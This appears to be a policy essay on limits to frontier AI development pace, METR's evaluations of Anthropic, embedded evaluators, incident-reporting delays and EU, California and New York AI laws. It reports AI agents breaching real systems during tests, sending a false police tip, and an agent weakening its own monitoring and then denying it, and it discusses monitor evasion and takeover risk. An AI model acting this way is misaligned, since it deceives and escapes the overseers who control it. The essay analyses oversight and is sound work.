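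This fits Amodei's description, but Lifland was estimating something else. Dangerous capabilities may come from a later model, which depends on years of research, new chips and the work of many people and AI systems. If one new model is held back for 30 days, researchers go without a somewhat better assistant for a month. They still have the old one, and they can run experiments on the computers that the training run would have used. By the time the company builds the dangerous model, it may have made up most of the lost month.

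The delay also happens only once, while a waiting period applies to every new model. That is why the 14-day wait has a larger effect in Lifland's estimates (about 2 or 4 weeks, depending on the milestone), although it is only a third as long. Those figures depend on Anthropic keeping to the wait throughout the period of rapid progress, which it has not yet promised to do.

The six weeks could still be useful. Lifland's figure of 2 to 3 days measures only the delay in capabilities, while Anthropic mainly wanted time for security and alignment. If its engineers used that time to halve the chance that a foreign government could steal the next model, the benefit would remain after the company had caught up with its old schedule. The staff transfers may matter more than the delay because they could last much longer.

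The waiting period also gives a rough idea of how much competition holds Anthropic back. Amodei wants the law to make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait on its own. That is about a sixth to a quarter of the wait he would accept if its rivals had to do the same.

### Would a longer halt by one company help?

RogerDearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, defended Anthropic's refusal to stop alone. He supposed that AI has about an 80 percent chance of going well if Anthropic builds it quickly, but only a 60 percent chance if a competitor does. Under those assumptions, if Anthropic stopped and nothing else changed, the chance of a good outcome would fall by 20 percentage points.

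But a halt by Anthropic might lead to a coordinated slowdown. Suppose that slowdown had a 95 percent chance of going well. Stopping would then be the better choice if it had more than a 57 percent chance of bringing the slowdown about. Few people would be so confident that governments and competitors would follow.

The calculation depends heavily on RogerDearnaley's assumption that Anthropic is much safer than its competitors. If the chance of a good outcome is 60 percent whichever company builds the AI, Anthropic doesn't lower that chance in this comparison by stopping, and even a 1 percent chance of persuading others makes stopping worthwhile. This explains some of the disagreement between Amodei and critics such as Zvi Mowshowitz, who think Anthropic's precautions are better than its rivals' but still far from adequate.

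The calculation also treats stopping as all or nothing. A company with a three-month lead could use two of those months for safety and still be ahead. In the model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, the purpose of a lead is to allow this safety work. A leading company that always uses its lead to get further ahead gains no safety from it.

### How long the United States could slow down

A law could hold all American developers to the same pace, but they would still have Chinese competitors. Lifland and colleagues estimate that the best American models are about 4 to 8 months ahead of China's. Amodei says the leading US companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead. Both estimates are rough, but either lead is much shorter than the many years Lifland thinks safety research needs.

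The United States could slow down for longer than these numbers suggest, because Chinese developers rely partly on American progress. They train models on the outputs of American ones, a technique called distillation, and use algorithms that American researchers discovered. They may also steal models or methods. If American companies slowed down, there would be less to copy. Lifland and colleagues estimate that China would take about a year to catch up if the United States halted completely.

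That estimate implies that China's progress depends heavily on copying. If the American lead is now steady, China takes about 4 to 8 months to reach the current American level. If it would need 12 months to get there alone, then without new American work it would progress at between one-third and two-thirds of its present speed.

Suppose the United States has a 6-month lead and cuts its speed in half. If China continues at full speed, it catches up after 12 months, and by then the United States has delayed its progress by 6 months. If China slows to three-quarters of its present speed because it has less to copy, it needs 24 months to catch up, and the American delay grows to 12 months. The US government could end the slowdown early if China came too close.

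Lifland and colleagues argue that slowing down while quickly improving security could leave the United States further ahead by the time models become superhuman. American companies' security is not good enough to keep out a determined government, so China could obtain a very advanced model soon after an American company built it. A slowdown would increase the lead only if companies used the time to improve security and their new defenses held.

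These two arguments are in tension. The better American companies become at preventing distillation and theft, the less their own speed affects China's. RogerDearnaley thought that Anthropic and OpenAI had already made distillation significantly harder and that Chinese companies were starting to fall behind as a result. If so, the American lead may grow, which would give the United States more time to slow down, but an American slowdown would also slow Chinese developers less.

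Anthropic puts more emphasis on chips. In its analysis of AI leadership in 2028, it describes computing power as the most important ingredient for frontier models and says democracies have a substantial lead in it. Anthropic wants them to avoid helping China catch up. Amodei therefore wants the United States to keep its export controls, which restrict chip sales to China, while seeking an agreement on AI safety. Supporters of pacing can cite the controls as a reason to slow down, because a country that is hard to catch has more time to be careful. But the controls may also increase the enmity that makes a race dangerous in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model.

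### A hotline but no common limit

President Trump met China's leader, Xi Jinping, in Washington in September 2026. Before the meeting, PBS News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on U.S.-China cooperation* (2026) noted that each country saw the other as the problem. Afterward, the White House announced steps toward a hotline for the two governments to report AI incidents. Amodei applauded this.

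A hotline could stop an accident from turning into a conflict. If an AI agent from an American company broke into Chinese hospitals, for example, American officials could explain that it was not a government attack and help shut the agent down. But a hotline does not limit what either country builds. The United States and the Soviet Union set one up in 1963 and did not sign their first agreement limiting nuclear arsenals until 1972. A hotline also would not help either country find out about work that the other wants to hide, so it would do little to support a promise to slow down only as long as the rival does.

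Trump has rejected closer cooperation with China on AI. Two days after the summit's main meetings, he told reporters that the United States "is not going to be putting on brakes", according to *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026). He said he would rather not work with China because "we're leading by a lot." He also said governing AI with Xi would hurt American companies, according to KSL's *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*. *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) says Trump's position contrasted even with Xi's.

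Countries can agree to slow down without sharing their methods. Trump is right that a leader who shares its methods can lose its lead, but inspectors could count chips or check what companies use them for without passing on any algorithms. If the lead is as large as Trump says, the United States could also slow down alone with less risk of losing it. The argument for racing would be stronger if China were only a few weeks behind.

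Other governments have tried to make progress without the two largest AI powers. On November 9, six countries, including France and Canada, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security along with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), the signatories promised to warn each other about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate." They did not set deadlines or agree on how much risk was acceptable. Google, Meta, the United States and China did not sign.

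The Paris Call therefore does little to change the choices in the payoff table. A signer that races faces no penalty, and one that slows down still has to compete with Google and Meta. The incident warnings could be useful anyway, since a company that learns how a rival's agents escaped can fix the same weakness in its own systems.

On November 23, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). Countries rarely negotiate agreements that fast. Even if they finished by November 2027, a misaligned swarm of AI agents could already be capable of taking over the internet by then, if Amodei's September forecast is right.

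## Can outsiders tell when a limit has been reached or a rule broken?

A country that promises to slow down only as long as its rival does needs a way to see what the rival is doing. Companies and regulators have the same problem. If-then commitments add another problem, because someone has to establish that a model has a dangerous capability before anyone can check whether its developer stopped at that point.

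Tests can miss dangerous models and raise false alarms about safe ones. Suppose developers test 100 models, 10 of which are dangerous, with a test that detects 80 percent of the dangerous models and raises a false alarm for 10 percent of the safe ones. Developers would halt 8 dangerous models and 9 safe ones, and 2 dangerous models would go undetected. More than half of the halts would be unnecessary, so a company facing an alarm could reasonably argue that it was probably false. A more sensitive test might catch all 10 dangerous models, but it would also flag more safe ones, and companies that had lost months to false alarms would be less willing to act on the next one.

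### Anthropic's threshold for automated research

Anthropic has changed its definition of dangerously automated AI research several times. Williams and Freund compare the wording before and after Anthropic rewrote its responsible scaling policy (RSP) in February 2026. Anthropic clarified the new wording that April.

| Version | A model crosses the threshold if it can | What someone has to find out |
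|---|---|---|
| 2.1 and 2.2, lower threshold | "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher at Anthropic" | Whether a model can do one particular job |
| 2.1 and 2.2, higher threshold | cause "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling" | How much faster AI is advancing |
| 3.0 | "compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into a single year" | The same, though progress could mean better models or more productive staff |
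| 3.1 | double the rate of progress in overall AI capabilities | How much faster models are improving, and how much of that is due to AI |

The lower of the old thresholds was the easiest to picture, because an evaluator could give a model a new researcher's assignments for a year and compare the results. But the word "fully" left room for argument, since a model might do 95 percent of the job and fail at the rest. When Anthropic decided in February that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, it admitted that such decisions required assessments "more subjective than we would like." It had already promised a report on the risk of sabotage for every new frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. That was a sensible precaution because the promise applied whether or not anyone declared the threshold crossed.

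The clarification in version 3.1 matters because a company could cross the threshold on one reading of version 3.0 and be far below it on the other. Under Ryan Greenblatt's formula for research progress, doubling the productivity of a company's researchers would speed up progress by a factor of only 2^0.55, or about 1.5, if computing power stayed the same.

The current threshold also takes time to measure. One good model could be a lucky result, so evaluators need to see several before they are confident that the trend has changed. If that takes six months, a company advancing at twice its old speed will have made what used to be a year's progress before anyone confirms the change.

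### Why a company might not declare a threshold crossed

As Anthropic argued when it rewrote the policy, a company has little reason to declare that a threshold has been crossed if doing so brings expensive safeguards or a pause. Its staff could avoid both without lying, by asking for one more test after each worrying result and accepting each reassuring result immediately.

Crossing the threshold now has milder consequences for Anthropic. Williams and Freund describe the main unconditional commitment at this point as pursuing the relevant goals in the company's safety roadmap. In November, Anthropic told financial regulators that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. That fits the argument that companies are more candid when the consequences are milder, but it is only one case, and AI had also improved a great deal since February.

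An outside body could make the decision instead, but it would need evidence that only the company has. Anthropic argued that no well-established organizations existed to do broader outside reviews. Williams and Freund replied that a promise to work with such organizations would encourage people to create them.

### From a staff survey to a trend line

For its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic surveyed staff about how they used its models and concluded that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low. METR (2026) reviewed that part of the report in May and found that the evidence did not adequately support the conclusion. The sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". The company had also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

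METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but for other reasons. By May, it had run its own tests of Claude Opus 4.6, and nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated research in any important field. METR recommended larger, more detailed surveys and evidence that would give earlier warning.

A deeper problem with surveys is that people are bad at judging how much AI speeds up their work. In a randomized experiment that METR published in 2025, experienced programmers took 19 percent longer on tasks when they could use AI, but believed it had made them about 20 percent faster. Today's tools are much better, so the slowdown is weak evidence of how they affect speed, but the error in people's estimates is still a reason to be cautious about survey answers.

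Ordinary tests have become less useful too. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic's best task-based tests had saturated, meaning that models did so well that their scores could no longer show how much better a new model was. In that report, Anthropic rated the risk from automated research "low", up from very low in February.

METR then got a much closer look between August 12 and October 29, when Anthropic gave it benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal training measurements, and time with researchers who could explain them (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). METR also learned when each model had become available to most of Anthropic's staff, which is a better starting date than public release for measuring how a model affects research. It did not ask to use the unreleased models itself.

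The public and private versions of Anthropic's August report differed slightly. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of 2. In the private version, it gave a central estimate of just under 2 and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

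In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

### What "twice as fast" leaves open

Most of the METR team concluded that by October 2026, Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Brinsa, they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate. Part of the evidence was that scores on an index combining many benchmarks had risen about 1.9 times as fast as before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other assumptions about how difficulty varies among the tasks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these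 assumptions fit the data about equally well.

Even a precise measurement showing that the speed of progress had doubled would not settle whether Anthropic had crossed its threshold, because the threshold covers only the speedup that AI causes. METR roughly estimated that AI accounted for 80 percent of the increase. On that estimate, if the speed went from 1 to 2, AI alone raised it to 1.8. For AI alone to double the speed, the total would have to reach 2.25. If Tadepalli is right that AI's share is below half, AI alone raised the speed to less than 1.5.

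METR's comparison also uses a different baseline from the threshold. METR compared Anthropic's recent speed with its speed in 2024 and 2025, while the threshold refers to AI progress from 2018 to 2024. Suppose a capability index rose 10 points a year in the earlier period and 14 in the later one. The threshold would be 20 points a year, and a company working at 1.5 times its 2024–2025 speed would pass it. Correcting for the baseline would therefore move the answer in the opposite direction from the adjustment for AI's share.

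Staff impressions do not help much in judging whether a limit has been reached. In informal polls, Anthropic employees estimated on average that the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Research may not speed up by the same amount, because a researcher may set up an experiment in an hour and then wait days for the computers to run it, and many quick experiments produce nothing useful.

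An experiment inside the company would provide better evidence. Anthropic could randomly assign some research projects to teams with its newest model and others to teams with a model from a year earlier, and let an outside evaluator compare what the teams achieved with the same computing power. This would separate AI's contribution from that of new staff and chips. It would also slow the company somewhat, and teams might learn from one another, which would make the difference look smaller. Evaluators would still need the benchmark trend to find out how fast the company as a whole was progressing.

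Outsiders have to take METR's word for the conclusion of its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), because they cannot repeat the analysis. The report discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it did not want confidential details to help other developers move faster. That is a real safety concern as well as a commercial one, since publishing methods for faster research could speed up the whole field.

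The redactions were much lighter earlier in the year, in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot assessment of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR wrote that, apart from the exceptions it noted, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. The two assessments covered different subjects, and research speed probably involves more trade secrets. If trade secrets explain the heavier redactions, limits on pace will be especially hard for the public to check.

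### Low risk because the models were not capable enough

METR also reviewed Anthropic's claim that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing goals of their own. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied entirely on the internal version of the August report. The reviewers called their work relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither, and the reviewers changed no conclusions during Anthropic's checks.

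Anthropic argued in its August report that its models were unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, and very unlikely to have severe, unnoticed misalignment across all their behavior. It also argued that if a model did misbehave in some situations, monitoring and other controls would probably prevent catastrophic harm. Anthropic listed weaknesses in its case, including the possibility that models recognized tests more often than it believed.

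METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but it based this mainly on the models not being capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and much less on their alignment training or Anthropic's safeguards. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher level of risk.

This kind of reassurance becomes weaker with every new model. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a model is badly misaligned, and monitoring would miss half of its attempts to cause harm. If an attempt that monitoring misses has a 1 in 1,000 chance of succeeding, the risk from one serious attempt is 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.001, or 1 in 20,000. If a later model's chance of success is 1 in 5, the risk rises to 1 in 100, even though alignment and monitoring are no worse. To return to the old level of risk, the company would have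 to reduce the chance of misalignment, the share of attempts that monitoring misses, or both, by a combined factor of 200.

After seeing the examples that Anthropic withheld from the public, METR's reviewers thought the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A company can have good reasons to withhold such examples, because details of a gap in monitoring could help an attacker or a misaligned model exploit it. But if what a company redacts is mostly its failures, the public version of a report will look better than the full one, even if every sentence in it is true.

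METR's *Updates* also lists two exercises in which outside researchers spent three weeks attacking a company's systems for monitoring its own AI agents. A METR employee found several new vulnerabilities at Anthropic in March, and a METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research found a number of them at OpenAI in October. Anthropic disclosed in its August report that it had failed to notice, at the time, an eleven-month gap in a safeguard against chemical and biological weapons.

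### How embedded evaluators work

The October review shows the limits of reading a company's own account. Embedded evaluators can look for evidence that the company did not think to include. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun work with employee-like access. Anthropic has given the team's six members equipment, workspace and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

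Anthropic can require narrow redactions in the team's reports but cannot veto the reports themselves (Boero 2026, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*). These terms are clearly better than those of the misalignment review. Anthropic also works with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, but its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

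*Our first phase of embedded assessments* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a similar program with four assessors, METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within a scope agreed with OpenAI and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay in publication. Using four groups reduces the risk from any one of them missing something or becoming too friendly with the company. The agreed scopes could still leave gaps. If one assessor studies alignment and another monitoring, neither may be checking whether staff used a new model for research before a waiting period ended.

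Preparing for an outside evaluation can reveal incidents that a developer's own search missed. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests for cases in which Claude had reached real systems, and found three. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that in August, while gathering material for METR, the outside evaluator, staff discovered a set of records that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident from January. Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million records and found no others of similar or greater severity.

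Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research center with some of those employees. Gyges thought that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit.

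An evaluator that takes no money from an AI company may still be cautious about angering it, because the company could withdraw the access the evaluator needs to do its job. Anthropic wants evaluators to hold no shares in the company and not to depend on it financially or operationally. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August, so it could probably survive losing one company's cooperation. But it also reports that AI companies have given it access to models and free use of them. Gyges made this criticism a month before Anthropic announced the detailed terms. The right to publish without a veto answers part of it, but the company can still end the arrangement.

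### The comparison with bank examiners

Anthropic has compared its METR team to resident bank examiners. The daily work may be similar, since both groups read internal records and talk to staff, but their legal positions are very different.

| | US bank examiners | METR at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Right to be there | Federal law | Anthropic's permission |
| Access to information | Can demand records and question bank officers under oath | Can ask, though Anthropic could decline individual requests during the autumn assessment |
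| Obstruction | A federal crime, with up to five years in prison | No specific offense |
| Power to change conduct | Their agency can order a bank to stop a practice, fine it or remove its executives | None, apart from reporting what they find |
| Publication | Findings are mostly confidential | Can publish conclusions, subject to redactions |

The last row favors METR. Bank examiners can keep quiet about a problem because their agency can force the bank to fix it, but METR has to rely on readers' reactions, so each redaction weakens its main source of influence.

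The law also protects bank examiners' independence. For example, a senior examiner who has been responsible for a bank generally has to wait a year before taking a job there. An organization that evaluates AI could write a similar waiting period into its employment contracts without waiting for legislation.

Legal powers help only if officials use them. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors, about three times as many as comparable banks, according to the Federal Reserve's own review. The supervisors had found many of the problems but had been slow to make the bank fix them. An AI regulator could make the same mistake, particularly if holding a company back would cost it billions of dollars. Still, the Federal Reserve had the power to act earlier, whereas if METR found an equally serious problem at Anthropic, it could only publish its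 conclusions.

### How long outsiders waited in 2026

Several incidents in 2026 show how long it can take for people outside a company to learn what its models have done.

| Incident | When it happened | When others learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| An OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal | June | The Australian government was told in September |
| A Claude model sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website | July | About two months later |
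| A Claude model entered a real system during a cybersecurity test | January | Anthropic found it in August and had published it by September 9 |

Australia's prime minister said the direct effects of the Medicare breach were minor but called it "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The Philadelphia tip, which concerned unsolved murders, ended up marked as spam, but the police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", Fortune reported in October. Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations after finding the tip and other unintended actions on real websites.

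Each delay can include both the time a company takes to notice an incident and the time it then takes to tell anyone. In the January case, the company took about seven months to notice and about one more to tell the public. A legal deadline for reporting incidents would shorten only the time between noticing and reporting, because a company cannot report something it has not found. Better logs and outside searches could help incidents get noticed sooner.

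These delays are long compared with the proposed limits on pace. A waiting period gives outsiders time to react only if they learn of problems well before it ends. If a new model did something alarming on its first day of testing and outsiders learned of it more than three months later, even a 90-day wait, the longest Amodei proposes, would be over. The company could already be using the model to build its successor.

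A breach of a limit on pace may also be harder to detect than these incidents. A government portal or police website has an owner outside the company who might notice an intruder. But if a developer secretly uses a new model for research during a waiting period, all the evidence is in the developer's own records. An auditor who can account for the company's computing power might notice the unexplained work, or an employee might report it.

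Even those records may become less reliable. In October, METR warned that AI systems were starting to cover up evidence of misbehavior, and urged companies to protect their logging tools as carefully as other critical security systems. That month, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had weakened the company's safety monitoring and then falsely denied doing so (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026). An evaluator checking such a company would need logs that neither its staff nor its models could alter.

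## What binding law has required so far

METR can work inside Anthropic only because Anthropic allows it, whereas a law can give outsiders rights that a company can't take back. The European Union, California and New York have each passed a law that covers frontier developers. The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025. California's SB 53, which the law firm Goodwin (2025) describes as the first frontier AI safety law in the United States, took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act, which the state rewrote before it took effect, applies from January 1, 2027.

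| | EU AI Act | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the heaviest duties | Providers of models presumed to pose "systemic risk" (above 10²⁵ FLOP) | Developers with a model above 10²⁶ FLOP and yearly revenue above $500 million | As in California |
| What they must write | Technical documentation and risk assessments | A public safety framework, and a report with each new model | As in California, plus a disclosure statement filed with the state |
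| What they must test | The model itself, including attempts to make it misbehave | Whatever their own framework says | Whatever their own framework says |
| When they must report incidents | "Without undue delay" | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours |
| Largest fine | 3% of worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
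| Who enforces it | European Commission, through its AI Office | State attorney general | Department of Financial Services |
| When it applies | August 2, 2025, with enforcement from August 2, 2026 | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |

### Which developers the laws cover

All three laws use training computation as a rough measure of capability. The law firm Steptoe explains that the EU presumes a model has the most dangerous kind of capabilities if it took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train. The Commission can also classify models trained with less computation this way. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold. The two states set their threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶ FLOP, so a model that took 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP would be subject to the EU's duties but not to either state law.

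DeepSeek-V3 was close to the frontier when it came out in December 2024, but it was trained with about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below all of these thresholds. If training methods keep getting about three times more efficient each year, in three years a developer could match one of today's 10²⁶ FLOP models with about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

The original text of New York's RAISE Act defined the largest developers by how much they spent on computing. Legislators agreed to replace this with the $500 million revenue threshold, according to the National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026). A revenue threshold is easy to check, but under it a laboratory that spends billions of investors' dollars on research and has almost no revenue faces lighter duties.

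### How the European code works

*Article 55* of the AI Act, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, requires the provider of a model with systemic risk to evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks it poses, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware from attackers. A company that sells such a model in Europe can't opt out of these duties. But they are very general, and the article doesn't specify which tests to run or how much risk is acceptable.

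The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025, supplies much of the missing detail. The Commission's *General FAQ* describes the code as a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the law. Companies that don't sign must demonstrate compliance through other means. The Commission promises signatories less administrative work and more legal certainty.

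A company that signs the code's safety and security chapter promises to write a framework that states how it will decide whether a risk is acceptable. It has to examine at least four dangers: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, loss of human control, cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation. Before it puts a model on the market, it normally sends the AI Office a report that describes its tests and safeguards and explains why the remaining risk is acceptable. Outside evaluators also have to test the model, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company can't find anyone qualified.

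The code also gives deadlines for first reports on incidents:

- two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, such as the theft of model weights
- ten days for a death
- fifteen days for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment

Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* names Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI as signatories of the code, and Microsoft also signed. Meta refused in July 2025, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it has to show in other ways that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright rules. Its partial signature makes little difference for catastrophic risk, because the chapter it signed covers that risk.

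Meta's refusal to sign the code matters more. Meta has the same duties under Article 55 as Google, but it has not agreed to the code's deadlines or its rules on outside testing. If Google skipped an outside evaluation without a valid reason, the AI Office could point to the clause Google signed. If Meta did the same, the office would have to argue that Meta's own tests were inadequate under a much vaguer law.

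A signatory could withdraw from the code, but it would still have to comply with the Act. It would therefore gain much less by withdrawing than a company gains by deleting a promise from its own website.

### What California and New York ask for

California's *SB 53* (2025) requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, protect their model weights and govern their own use of their models. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Developers must review their framework every year and publish a report on each new model by the day they release it.

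SB 53 covers internal deployment more directly than most rules of conduct do. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. The law also protects employees who report catastrophic dangers, which helps expose breaches because most of the evidence is inside the company.

California's duty to report incidents is narrow. Most events that count as a "critical safety incident" involve death, injury or an actual catastrophe. The main exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. No injuries were reported when OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, so whether such an incident is reportable could depend on whether the agents deceived OpenAI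 and whether the deception showed enough added risk. The developer makes that judgment first.

The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) replaced most of the state's original law. The new version closely follows California's law but differs in a few important ways, according to the law firm Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Developers have less time to report an incident than in California, and large developers pay for the state office that oversees them.

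New York's choice of regulator may prove to be the most important difference. The state's Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks and insurers, gets broad authority to write rules as well as enforce them (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). The department could therefore make some requirements more specific without a new law.

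### A duty to follow a policy the company wrote

The American laws mostly turn a company's own promises into legal duties. Large developers in New York must "implement, publish, and adhere to" their frameworks, according to the law firm Davis Polk. This improves on voluntary policies because a company that ignores its published framework is now breaking the law, though the company still decides what the framework contains.

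Suppose developers A and B each have a model that can break into 30 percent of the networks in a test. A's framework commits it to not releasing a model that scores above 20 percent. B's commits it to "consider further safeguards" for models with significant cyber capabilities. If both release their models unchanged, A has broken the law, while B has complied as long as it considered further safeguards. A, the more careful company, has taken on more legal risk, which gives its lawyers a reason to recommend B's wording next year.

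Company A can also change its limit. Under SB 53, a developer that materially modifies its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons. Company A could therefore raise its limit from 20 to 40 percent, release the model the next day and explain the change weeks later. If the legislature had written the 20 percent limit into the statute, neither company could change it or release its model.

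In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model as a high cybersecurity risk, and its framework appeared to require safeguards against misalignment for such models. OpenAI told Fortune that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require those safeguards only when a model could also work autonomously for long periods, which it did not think this one could do. To pursue the case, a regulator would have had to dispute OpenAI's account of what it had meant.

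That same month, Anthropic removed the promise to pause from its responsible scaling policy (RSP). SB 53, which had been in force for 54 days, did not forbid the change.

Under European law, signatories to the code write their own criteria for acceptable risk, but they also have to satisfy Article 55, and the Commission decides whether they have. A company with very loose criteria could follow its framework perfectly and still be in breach. The weakness is that Article 55 sets no numerical limit on risk, so the Commission would have to defend its own view of how much is too much.

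### Whether any of the laws can stop a model

The European Commission has the strongest power in any of the three laws. *Article 93* lets it request that a provider reduce a serious risk, or restrict sales of a model, withdraw it or recall it. The Commission can fine a provider that refuses. It can also accept a provider's offer to reduce a risk and make that offer binding.

The Commission's power to order a model withdrawn covers only the European market. A developer that received such an order would have to switch the model off for customers in the EU and would lose that income. It could still sell the model in the United States, use it for research there, and start training its next model the following day. The lost income might persuade the developer to fix the problem, but the order would not halt development.

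The code goes further on paper. Signatories promise to proceed with a model's development, sale or use only if they have determined that its risks are acceptable. A company that found unacceptable risks halfway through training and could not reduce them would have to stop. This is the closest any of the three regimes comes to a conditional pause, although the company sets the criteria and makes the first judgment.

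The EU AI Act may not cover models that a developer keeps for its own use. It excludes models used for research or development before they go on the market, as IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* points out. The Commission's guidelines treat a model's life as beginning with its main training run, and the Commission expects developers of models headed for the market to start assessing risks then. But a developer that never sold its best model in Europe, and used it only to build later ones, would have a good argument that the Act did not apply. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) says that an exception for purely internal use does not extend to models with systemic risk, but this matters mainly when the company uses the model inside the EU.

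Neither American law lets officials block a training run or a release, though both states considered stronger versions. California's SB 1047 would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and would have let the attorney general ask a court to step in. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. The RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 had a similar ban on deployment. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it, she complained that it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity." The phrase "unreasonable risk" is vague, but the amendments that produced the final version removed the ban instead of defining the phrase.

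### Fines measured against revenue

OpenAI's revenue in 2025 was about $13 billion, or roughly $1.5 million an hour. California's maximum fine for one violation equals about 40 minutes of that revenue, and New York's maximum for a repeated violation equals about two hours. New York's original bill allowed fines ten times as high, up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a repeated one, but even $30 million is less than a day of OpenAI's revenue.

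The EU's maximum fine, 3 percent of annual revenue, would be $390 million, or 11 days of revenue. Unlike the American fines, this limit rises with a company's revenue. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, which has revenue of about $400 billion, it would be $12 billion. The Commission can also fine a company just for obstructing a request for information, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

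Suppose a company of OpenAI's size could earn an extra $300 million by releasing a model six weeks before the safeguards in its framework were ready. Even if it were sure to be fined $1 million, it would lose only a third of 1 percent of that gain. The EU's maximum fine of $390 million would deter the company if it thought the chance of paying it was above 77 percent (300 ÷ 390), but few companies would expect that from a new regulator that had yet to fine anyone. A violation can also embarrass a company and help people who sue it. Still, the American fines are far too small to enforce a delay, though they make sense as penalties for failing to file a report.

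### The Commission's first four months of enforcement

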